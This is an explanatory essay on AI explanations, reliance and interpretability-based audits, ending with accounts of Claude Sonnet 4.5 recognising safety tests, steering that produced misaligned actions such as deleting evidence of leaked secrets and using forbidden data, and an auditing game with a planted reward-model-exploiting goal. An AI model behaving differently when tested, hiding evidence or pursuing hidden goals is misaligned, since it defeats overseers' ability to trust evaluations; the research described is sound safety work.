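Without the explanation the best possible result was 80%, so the explanation can improve the result by up to 2.5 percentage points. Now suppose the explanation instead sorts the applications into two halves, and the system is right 85% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The officer should still follow the system in both halves, so the result stays at 80% even though the officer has learned something true about the system.

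The explanation's value also depends on which applications the officer judges well. If the officer struggles with the same applications as the system, the officer might be right 80% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second. Following the system would then be best even in the second half, where it is right only 65% of the time, so the explanation would add nothing instead of 2.5 points.

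Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. Someone who wants to evaluate an explanation first has to specify the decision: the possible states of the world and their probabilities, the available actions, and how good each action is in each state. The value of any piece of information is then

best expected result with the information − best expected result without it

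In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, one that finds nothing scores 0, and doing no biopsy scores 0.5. The doctor should do a biopsy when the probability of disease is above 50%, so information about a patient is useful only if it can move the probability across that threshold. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, the researchers estimated that the available information could raise the doctor's score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best score possible without that information.

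They also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's inputs and prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them, because the calculation cannot add information that the inputs lack. Such explanations can therefore help people only because people fail to extract everything useful from the inputs. In the loan example, an ideal officer could tell from the application which half it belonged to.

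The proof assumes that this ideal officer also knows how often every combination of inputs and outcomes occurs. Nobody knows this for a new kind of applicant or a failure that has never happened, and studying a model's mechanism might supply some of the missing knowledge. The result is a good reason to expect little from explanations of single decisions when the user is already skilled at the task, but it does not show that studying mechanisms is pointless.

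Guo and colleagues distinguish how much an explanation could help an ideal user, how much it could add to the decisions people already make, and how much people actually improve. This can show in advance that an experiment is unlikely to succeed. They reanalysed a study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, and found that the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, which helps explain why those people hardly improved.

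The best explanation for a user may therefore focus on what the user has missed. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests highlighting information that the AI's predictions reflect but people's decisions do not. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) chooses information by what it reveals about the right decision as well as by how it affected the AI's prediction. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies the idea to written records by training language models to point out useful information that the decision-maker has not used. These methods could help a loan officer while giving a poor picture of how the loan model works.

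An auditor cannot accept that trade, because the auditor's decision is about the model itself. Guo and colleagues tested their method on a small audit. The auditor had to distinguish a model trained on data that included toxic comments from one trained on data without them, using a list of the most important sparse autoencoder features. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal auditor could use, but a language model standing in for the human auditor did not make full use of it. Its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 points with five.

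### Relying on a system without understanding it

A user can also learn where a system is right by checking its results, without an explanation of how it works. Some writers on medical AI doubt that this is enough. They argue that the most accurate systems are too complex to explain, and that nobody can judge whether an unexplained system deserves trust. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) find this conclusion odd, since accuracy should presumably count in a system's favour. They argue that complexity makes a network's explanation harder to understand but does not make the network less explainable.

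Computational reliabilism, a theory that Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018, justifies reliance without such an explanation. It adapts the older philosophical idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, people are justified in believing what they see even if they know nothing about the eye. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies this idea to a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose it recommends is right, even though none of them can follow the calculation.

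Durán (*Beyond transparency*, 2025) distinguishes reliability from a good track record. A reliable system has a propensity to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. People cannot observe a propensity directly, so they must infer it from what Durán calls reliability indicators. Some of these measure technical performance, such as error rates and comparisons with clinical data. Others concern how well the system fits established science and expert knowledge, and whether other researchers have tested it, debated it and replicated its results.

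Durán uses a face classifier to show why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and it scored 0.95 out of 1 on a common measure of how well it told the two groups apart. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, it did no better than chance, so it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably call a person a criminal on this basis, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network ignored. A reliabilist who looked only at test results would have accepted the classifier, so the indicators have to provide the grounds for rejecting it.

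Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe an objection to basing trust on transparency rather than reliability. Researchers often explain an opaque model with a second tool, and then need a reason to believe that tool. Explaining it with a third tool only repeats the problem. This is a fair criticism of explanations that people accept because they look plausible. But researchers can also test an explanation without a third tool, for example by using it to predict the effect of an ablation. They would then believe the explanation because its predictions are accurate, which is a reliabilist reason. Transparency and reliabilism are also compatible in practice, since Durán and Jongsma count transparency as one indicator of reliability.

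People can be justified in believing a prediction and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that reliably predicts which premature babies are at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could believe the prediction and say they were putting safety first.

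### Objections to computational reliabilism

One difficulty is that a single decision belongs to many processes, which can differ in reliability. In the loan example, the system is right on 80% of all applications but only 65% of those in the harder half. Both figures apply to an application in that half, but an officer who is right 70% of the time should follow the system by the first figure and overrule it by the second. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

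Durán answers that a system may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement. This answer is sensible, but someone still has to find out where the system stops being reliable. Separate test results for each group of cases can show this if the groups are known and large enough. Otherwise an explanation that sorts the cases may be the best available guide, so the generality problem gives reliabilists a reason to want explanations.

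Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that the process must also include the person who reads the result. They discuss a robot that maps radiation for the police, but only radiation from solid objects. An officer who does not know this could see a correct map of a contaminated laboratory and wrongly conclude that the room was safe. The same output can therefore give a trained user a justified belief and a novice an unjustified one. Durán acknowledged in 2025 that the process is broader than the algorithm, but Schmidt and Blatt reply that he has not worked out what follows from this.

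They add that a system should be more reliable when the stakes are higher, and that most users cannot assess its reliability themselves. They want independent certifiers to do this, with access to a description of the system's main components, the important design choices and the problems its developers expect. This description is far less than a complete account, but it means that reliabilism still requires some information about a system's inner workings.

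Reliability is harder to establish for new kinds of input. By Durán's definition, a reliable system must also do well on relevant cases that nobody has tested, but the definition does not provide evidence that it will. Reliabilists can point to tests on unfamiliar data and to a system's fit with established science. If two dose calculators have the same test score, the one that reflects known pharmacology gives more reason for confidence about an unusual patient. Durán also accepts that any judgement of reliability is provisional and that repeated failures should overturn it. That is reasonable for a lender, who can absorb some bad loans while learning from them, but it helps little when the first failure would be catastrophic.

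Testing can also mislead when a system behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test conditions and reduced emissions only then. Some language models can also recognise tests. A reliabilist can correctly reply that such a system is not reliable, because reliability also depends on how it behaves in ordinary use. But someone who has to decide before ordinary use begins can't tell from the test results, which look good either way. They could disguise the tests, monitor the system after release or look for evidence inside it. Computational reliabilism allows all of these, so the case for doing without transparency is strongest for systems like the dose calculator, where there is little reason to suspect that behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use.

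### Overseeing a lender with different goals

Volkswagen's software deceived regulators because the company's interests conflicted with theirs. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a milder conflict, between a lender with a credit-scoring model and a regulator that cannot grasp the whole model. The regulator first sets requirements for a short summary of the model. The lender then chooses the model it likes best among those whose summaries meet the requirements.

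To solve this game, Blattner and colleagues make several assumptions:

- The lender wants the most accurate predictions, measured by squared error.
- The summary is a linear regression, which approximates the model's scores by a weighted sum of a few variables.
- The regulator would prefer somewhat different scores from the lender.
- Both sides know the same facts about borrowers, so only the model's complexity stands in the regulator's way.

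Under these assumptions, the regulator controls the part of the model that appears in the summary and the lender controls the rest. Suppose the model considers whether applicants have defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. People with such credit lines are more likely to repay in good times but less likely to in a recession. The lender wants the model to use the average effect, while the regulator wants the credit line to count against the applicant because it worries about recessions. If the summary is based on past defaults, the lender can still treat credit lines as it likes, so the regulator needs a summary based on credit lines to settle the disagreement.

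The regulator could instead allow only models that are simple enough to understand completely, such as a weighted sum of five variables. It could then dictate the entire model, but the model would predict less well, which is a cost to the regulator as well as the lender. Blattner and colleagues prove that a complex model with a summary is better for the regulator exactly when

the part of the disagreement that the summary misses < the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model misses

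Both sides of the inequality are average squared errors. Requiring full transparency is therefore inefficient unless the disagreement is large or hard to summarise, or a simple model is already almost as good as the regulator's ideal.

Requiring a tool to be simple can even create a conflict between its developer and its user. A hospital might buy a screening tool from a company that developed it for a different mix of patients. If the tool can be as complex as necessary, both want the best prediction for each patient. A simple tool has to be less accurate for some patients to do better for others, and the hospital and the company would make that compromise differently because their patients differ.

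Blattner and colleagues also prove that, when the two sides want different scores for the same applicants, the regulator does best with a summary of the variables that capture most of that difference. Many explanation tools instead try to capture as much as possible of a model's overall behaviour. Their summaries can include variables that strongly affect the model's scores but aren't a source of conflict, which wastes some of the regulator's limited attention.

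They tested this on about 300,000 American credit card accounts, with 518 variables for each borrower. The lender wanted accurate predictions, while the regulator also wanted similar average scores for minority and non-minority borrowers. Every summary used five variables, and the lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The approval gap is the difference between the approval rates of non-minority and minority applicants:

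| Rule for the lender | Approval gap, in percentage points | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Simple model chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Any model, with limits on a general summary | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Any model, with limits on a targeted summary | About 0 | 0.103 |

The targeted summary almost eliminated the gap, and the model still predicted better than the simple model. The general summary relied mostly on records of missed payments and debt collection, which predict default. The targeted summary included variables such as the average credit limit, which better indicate a borrower's group.

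Targeting helped much less in a second test, in which the regulator cared about losses in a recession. The regulator's measure of error fell from 0.178 with no limits to 0.156 with either summary. The variables that best summarised the model were already similar to those at the centre of the disagreement, so targeting could add little.

These results support narrow explanations, but they do not show that a complete account would be worse. "Fully transparent" here means a simple model that replaces the complex one, not a full explanation of the complex one. The theory assumes that the regulator cannot understand the complex model. If the regulator could, a summary would have no advantage. The theory also assumes that the lender wants accuracy and does not try to undo the regulator's limits. A lender that wanted to discriminate could look for ways to do so in the part of the model that the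 summary leaves out.

The regulator must also know which problems to look for. A summary designed to reveal racial disparities may miss excessive risk in a recession, and the lender controls whatever the summary leaves out. A five-variable summary designed for either purpose would probably also miss a rule that affects one applicant in a million.

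## Whether explanations help people rely on AI well

In Blattner and colleagues' theory, the regulator always makes the best possible use of a summary, but people often don't. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how people respond when a system explains its advice.

Early results were mostly discouraging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that simpler models did not help people catch errors. Seeing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice a large error, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the case. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises both results.

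Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2023. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes the 2023 study's five experiments. In them, explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy enough to understand that people could check the answer with little effort. People also used the explanations more often when they earned more for good performance.

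### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of tasks in which each decision was either right or wrong. People who received AI advice with an explanation did about 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked alone, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received AI advice without an explanation. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, where the standard deviation between participants was 11.5 percentage points, the 0.09 difference would be about one percentage point.

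Even that average may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the advantage was 0.05, which Haag could not distinguish from zero, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference. After Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, the rest varied little more than they would by chance, so the small average does not seem to result from many large gains and losses cancelling out.

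Haag measured the share of correct decisions, which can rise because people judge the advice better or just because they follow a fairly accurate system more often.

### Following more advice without catching more errors

Mishra and colleagues' experiment separates these two possibilities. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All of them had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none did so professionally. Each person saw 16 real listings, with photographs, technical details and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts had supplied the right answers, and the researchers selected listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

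The model assessed each price once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment, which was the overall advice, while others saw all three. Half of each group also received short written explanations.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
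| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| All three assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All three assessments, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The researchers counted every correct decision as appropriate reliance. By this measure, explanations improved reliance by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall advice and by 3.8 points for people who saw all three assessments. Across both groups, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people with explanations did not override wrong advice more often. They overrode it 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for people without explanations.

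The improvement therefore depended on how accurate the AI was. If p is the share of advice that is right, then

correct decisions = p × (right advice followed) + (1 − p) × (wrong advice overridden)

The AI was right 75% of the time, and the group with the fullest display did 5.1 points better than the group with the plainest. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right only half the time, the difference would have been 0.6 points. With an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fullest display would have made their decisions worse. Participants who followed the AI every time would have been right on 75% of the listings, more than any group achieved.

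The experiment could have missed a small improvement in catching errors, since each person saw only about four pieces of wrong advice. The overall benefit of explanations is also uncertain, because it was barely significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned.

Participants also read too much into agreement between the AI's assessments of the photographs and the technical details. The AI was equally accurate whether or not the two agreed, but when people could see that they agreed, they followed right advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). Seeing a disagreement had almost no effect. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

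Casolin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs. Participants answered before and after seeing a suggestion from an AI that was right on seven of the 12. Without explanations, participants who were wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer 41% of the time, and those who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice 89% of the time. When the AI also showed two similar images from its training data, the figures were 49% and 79%. When it highlighted the influential parts of those images as well, they were 50% and 73%. Final accuracy differed little between the groups but was highest, at 67%, without explanations.

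In a second task, participants predicted what the AI would suggest for new images. Explanations that included similar images appeared to help, at least when the images were well chosen. People can therefore become better at predicting a model and still accept more of its mistakes.

### Putting the evidence within reach

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could check the verdict against the two documents on which the AI had based it.

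Without explanations, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither type of explanation changed these rates significantly. The researchers designed the explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance, but people who saw them still used 32% of the wrong verdicts.

People checked less when they were given explanations. Of those without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10–28% of people clicked on them. Putting the documents next to the verdict probably made checking much easier. But because everyone had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents improved people's decisions.

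The study is also a chapter of a PhD thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026). Sun distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how much sense it makes to people, and from its utility, which is how much it helps them with their task. Sun argues that no single form of explanation is enough for every task, whether it highlights input words, gives reasons in prose or sets out step-by-step reasoning.

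Showing people the evidence for an AI's answers does not always change how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks an AI's answers about research papers into claims and shows the evidence for each one. The 26 people who tested it trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Measuring trust alone would have made the interface seem more effective than it was.

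### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

Explanations might work better if people saw them only when they needed them. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested this with laypeople who answered school science questions and doctors who diagnosed invented patients. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. They answered each problem before and after seeing the AI's advice, then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

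Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They also rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer only when a user's trust was 4 or below, which reduced underreliance by 13–31% and raised accuracy by 10–19% in those cases. When trust was above 8, the AI instead gave reasons it might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10–23%. Using both methods worked better than using either alone.

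Doctors who saw supporting explanations every time were less accurate than doctors who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations expose people to many misleading ones, since the AI's explanations were just as fluent when its answers were wrong.

In another test with laypeople, a ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high, even though it gave them no new information. Some of the benefit of counterarguments may therefore come from making people stop and think.

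These results are promising but not conclusive. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to groups at random, but the moments of low or high trust in each group came from different people with different histories. Each group had only 20 doctors. Outside the laboratory, an assistant would also need a measure of its user's trust, which the researchers could not reliably infer from behaviour alone.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also supports giving arguments on both sides. In its experiment the AI was right half the time, and explanations that argued both for and against its answer led to good performance and little trust in wrong answers. People who said they could not solve a problem themselves did much better with these explanations, or with the AI's reasoning or a summary of it, than with the answer alone. Explanations can clearly help in some settings,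 but counterarguments are also likely to look better when half of the AI's answers are wrong, because general scepticism then leads people to reject fewer correct answers.

### Advice that is right for the wrong reasons

When a question has no agreed right answer, people may judge an adviser by its reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire. Participants then read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation.

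Three advisers made recommendations to someone who cared more about friendship than achievement. The first recommended going to the party to show care for the friend. The second also recommended going, but because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home, saying that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar problem, they picked the third type 40% of the time and the first 31%. They picked the second type, which gave the right advice for the wrong reasons, 29% of the time.

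This preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. They became relatively more likely to choose the adviser whose decision and reasons both matched their values, although no adviser was a clear favourite. They rejected all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult an adviser, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them.

The experiment shows that stated reasons can influence which system people turn to, but it does not measure whether people relied on the advisers appropriately. The researchers generated each reply to fit a chosen combination of decision and reason, so the reasons did not indicate how the adviser would decide other cases on its own. They also assumed that a person's general values show which option they favour in each dilemma, so some people who chose the third adviser may simply have agreed with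 its recommendation.

### Checking the answer or being persuaded

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a mechanism that fits most of these results: an explanation helps people and AI do better together than either could alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For example, finding a way through a maze can take a long time, but if an explanation shows the proposed route, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, that answer is wrong, but another route may still exist.

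Most explanations are less useful for checking a model's output. A list of the features that influenced a price estimate may describe the model perfectly but give no evidence about whether the price is fair. A loan officer who learns that a model refused an applicant mainly because of a missed payment can check whether the payment was missed, but even if it was, the explanation does not show whether the applicant would repay a new loan.

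When people cannot check an answer, an explanation mostly makes it more persuasive. This would explain why Mishra and colleagues' participants followed more advice without catching more errors. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

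However, explanations do not always persuade. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people trusted a system less when given full explanations of its decisions than when given none, possibly because the full explanations were too long or complicated. Shorter explanations, which compared the system's choice with an alternative, led to higher trust than the full ones. Greater reliance does not always mean that people were blindly persuaded, either. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations that gave ranges of input values that would have changed the AI's decision. These increased reliance only when participants could see all the relevant information about a case, which suggests that people may have compared the explanation with the facts.

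People can also learn when to trust a system by finding out afterwards whether it was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI to the better of the two working alone. When people received explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they received both, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included no benefit. Only ten of the studies gave any participants feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

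The verification account still needs more direct tests, because few experiments have made answers easier to check while keeping everything else the same. The work of Vasconcelos and colleagues comes closest. Haag prefers a broader theory, in which an explanation helps when its form suits the task. The two theories overlap, since a suitable form may make an answer easier to check, but the verification account predicts more specifically that a useful explanation should help people accept more correct advice without also accepting more wrong advice.

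### From short experiments to experts and auditors

The typical study in Berger and colleagues' analysis had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. Mishra and colleagues' participants finished in a median of 17 minutes and received a fixed payment, so they earned nothing extra for catching an error. Loan officers and doctors have more at stake and use the same system for months, which gives them more reason to check its answers and more time to learn its weaknesses. But their feedback is often slow or incomplete. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

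Experts can also check things that laypeople cannot. In Mishra and colleagues' study, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. But expertise does not remove the risk of persuasion, as Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with doctors showed. That experiment was a short online task with multiple-choice diagnoses, so it is only limited evidence about how doctors use AI in a hospital.

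The results apply least well to auditors. An auditor wants to know how a model behaves across many cases and can spend days testing an explanation, for example by changing an applicant's postcode and running the model again. None of these experiments gave people such a task or that much access to the model. Most also used explanations that language models wrote to argue for an answer, and did not test whether the explanations described the computation that produced the answer. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how useful a faithful account of a model's mechanism would be to someone who can test it.

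## Narrow explanations used to audit models before release

Before a model is released, a company's safety researchers can run thousands of tests, search the training data and change the model's activations, which the participants in these experiments could not do. The researchers want to know whether the model's good test results will carry over to ordinary use, and what causes any strange behaviour they have seen. They do not need a complete account of the model to answer these questions. Since 2025, partial knowledge of models' internals has helped with both, although simpler methods have often done as well or better.

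### The proxy-task method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, used to aim to explain language models completely. In late 2025 it announced a switch to pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers use whatever partial understanding helps with a chosen safety problem. Researchers disagree about whether the rest of the field should do the same, but anyone can use the team's approach.

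The team cares most about future models, which nobody can study yet. It therefore works on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals concerning future ones. If the goal is to catch a model that secretly works against its developers, a project might go like this:

1. State the goal and explain why reaching it would make AI safer.
2. Choose a task on existing models with a clear measure of success, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.
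3. Ask whether success on the task would really be evidence of progress towards the goal. If not, choose a different task.
4. Try the cheapest methods, such as questioning the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe.
5. Develop something more complicated only if these fail, and compare it with them on the same task.
6. Keep looking for ways to score well on the task without getting any closer to the goal.

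Without that last check, researchers may keep improving a score that no longer measures anything useful. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that lies without writing that it intends to.

A project can also start from curiosity about something odd in a model. The team then sets a time limit, ideally about two weeks, after which it asks the researchers to show that their discovery helps with some task. If they think they know why a model behaves as it does, the task can be to predict what it will do in a new situation and check. The team lets them choose the task after making the discovery, which is a weaker test than fixing it in advance because they can search for a task on which the discovery happens to help.

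### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

The team came to this method partly through its work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful.

The team learned more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. The researchers predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar requests better than an ordinary probe, because a feature for harmful intent should respond however the user words the request. They were mostly wrong, and ordinary probes did better. One likely reason is that a probe can use any direction in the activations, whereas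 the feature-based classifier can use only the features the autoencoder found, which may not include one for harmful intent. Autoencoders also did poorly when researchers used them to make a model forget chosen knowledge.

They were more useful when nobody knew what to look for. Researchers used them to discover that language models represent whether they know any facts about the person or thing in a question, and that Claude plans its rhymes. A probe could not have led to either discovery by itself, because someone first has to choose the property it detects and collect labelled examples.

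The team concluded that researchers who already know what they want to detect should collect examples and train a probe. It cut back its own work on autoencoders because it thought the field was spending more effort on them than the results justified, but it did not consider them useless. An auditor may well need both methods, because a probe suits a known danger, such as requests for help with weapons, while an autoencoder's list of features might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to label.

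### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

In 2025 interpretability researchers took part in Anthropic's decision about releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic tested the model on 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, the model works for a company and has been sharing the company's secrets with students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan may expose this, and that it can delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions (ones its developers would not want) in about 11% of the scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 took none.

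But in over 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that it seemed to be in a test, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's report on testing the model. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. As with Volkswagen's cars, good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of behaviour in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness was partly responsible for its low rates of deception, Fortune (2025) reported.

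To find what had changed inside the model, Anthropic's researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on its middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the finished one. Several of the features whose activity had grown most on these tests concerned fake or fictional content. One responded to false statements and made-up terms, and another to text that looked machine-generated. On the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured the features only while the model was reading, so the features could not have been reacting to anything the model had written about being in a test.

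They also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. To do so, they replaced the score that the model gives each possible next word with

amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

If α is 1, a word that scores 5 in the new model and 3 in the old one gets a 7. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier. It also mentioned them in some scenarios where Sonnet 4.5 had not, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

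The researchers then used steering to find out whether this affected the model's behaviour. They chose 14 directions in the activations that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were autoencoder features. The other four came from pairs of opposite sentences. For instance, they took the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario", which leaves a direction for fiction. They suppressed one direction at a time while the model worked through the scenarios. Every one of the 14 made it mention tests less often, and some also led to misaligned actions. They repeated the experiment on two other sets of tests:

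| Test | How often the unaltered model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, most effective direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Chances to commit financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

To check whether any strong disturbance would make the model behave badly, the researchers suppressed ten random features with the same strength on the 100 scenarios. The model mentioned tests somewhat less but took no misaligned actions.

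### What the 8% figure measures

The 8% figure is for the most effective of 14 directions, and most of the others gave between 1% and 5% or nothing at all. It also rests on eight or nine scenarios out of 100. If the scenarios were a random sample, eight would be consistent with any rate from about 4% to 15%. But Anthropic had designed them to tempt the model, so they were not a random sample of ordinary use. The experiment therefore does not support the claim, which people sometimes make, that 8% is the model's true rate of misalignment and that the tests had hidden it.

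The steering may also have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. When the researchers suppressed one of the directions in the compliance scan scenario, the model deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether it should. Unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually do write such reasoning, so the steering may have impaired the model's thinking. A direction for fiction could also overlap with one for ethical conduct, in which case suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, since the sentence pairs do not mention right or wrong.

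The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that recognising tests partly explains the model's perfect score. Some of the evidence for this does not involve steering. The researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios ten times on an earlier version of the model and excluded the answers that mentioned a test. In the remaining answers, the activity of four of the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance, so evaluation awareness explains only a small part of the variation.

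The model had probably improved in other ways too. Even when steered with the most effective direction, it took fewer misaligned actions than Sonnet 4, whose rate on the research sabotage scenarios was over 40%. When the researchers steered the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 in the same way, its rate of misaligned actions rose much more, in some cases above Sonnet 4's. Later training had therefore made good behaviour less dependent on recognising a test. Noticing a test may also remind a model of its principles, so the result does not mean that the model was scheming to pass.

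The researchers also steered the model during longer simulated tasks, in which another AI system acted as an auditor. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". Normally it left the data alone. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, it used the data and wrote that this violated the policy. Across these tasks, no form of steering made its behaviour more concerning than Sonnet 4's.

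This gave the people deciding on the release reasonable evidence that the model was no worse than its predecessors, whereas the score of 0% alone might have meant nothing. Anthropic did not need to know how the model recognises tests, and says it does not understand the mechanism. It did not strictly need a sparse autoencoder either, since the directions from pairs of sentences worked about as well. But the comparison of the two versions had shown that fake and fictional content was worth investigating. Anthropic also acknowledged that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in artificial tests would not be enough, and that it needed more realistic tests.

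In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. In another system card, Anthropic describes suppressing evaluation awareness again, and monitoring features to investigate cases where a model had left out concerning information. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

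### Looking for a goal that somebody planted

Anthropic could not check its result against a known answer, because nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would act if it never suspected a test. Auditing games avoid this problem because one group secretly trains a flaw into a model, which another group then has to find.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised such a game in 2025. They gave a model the hidden goal of getting high scores from its reward model, the system that rates its answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it began to exploit others as well. Four teams that knew nothing about this investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the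 goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

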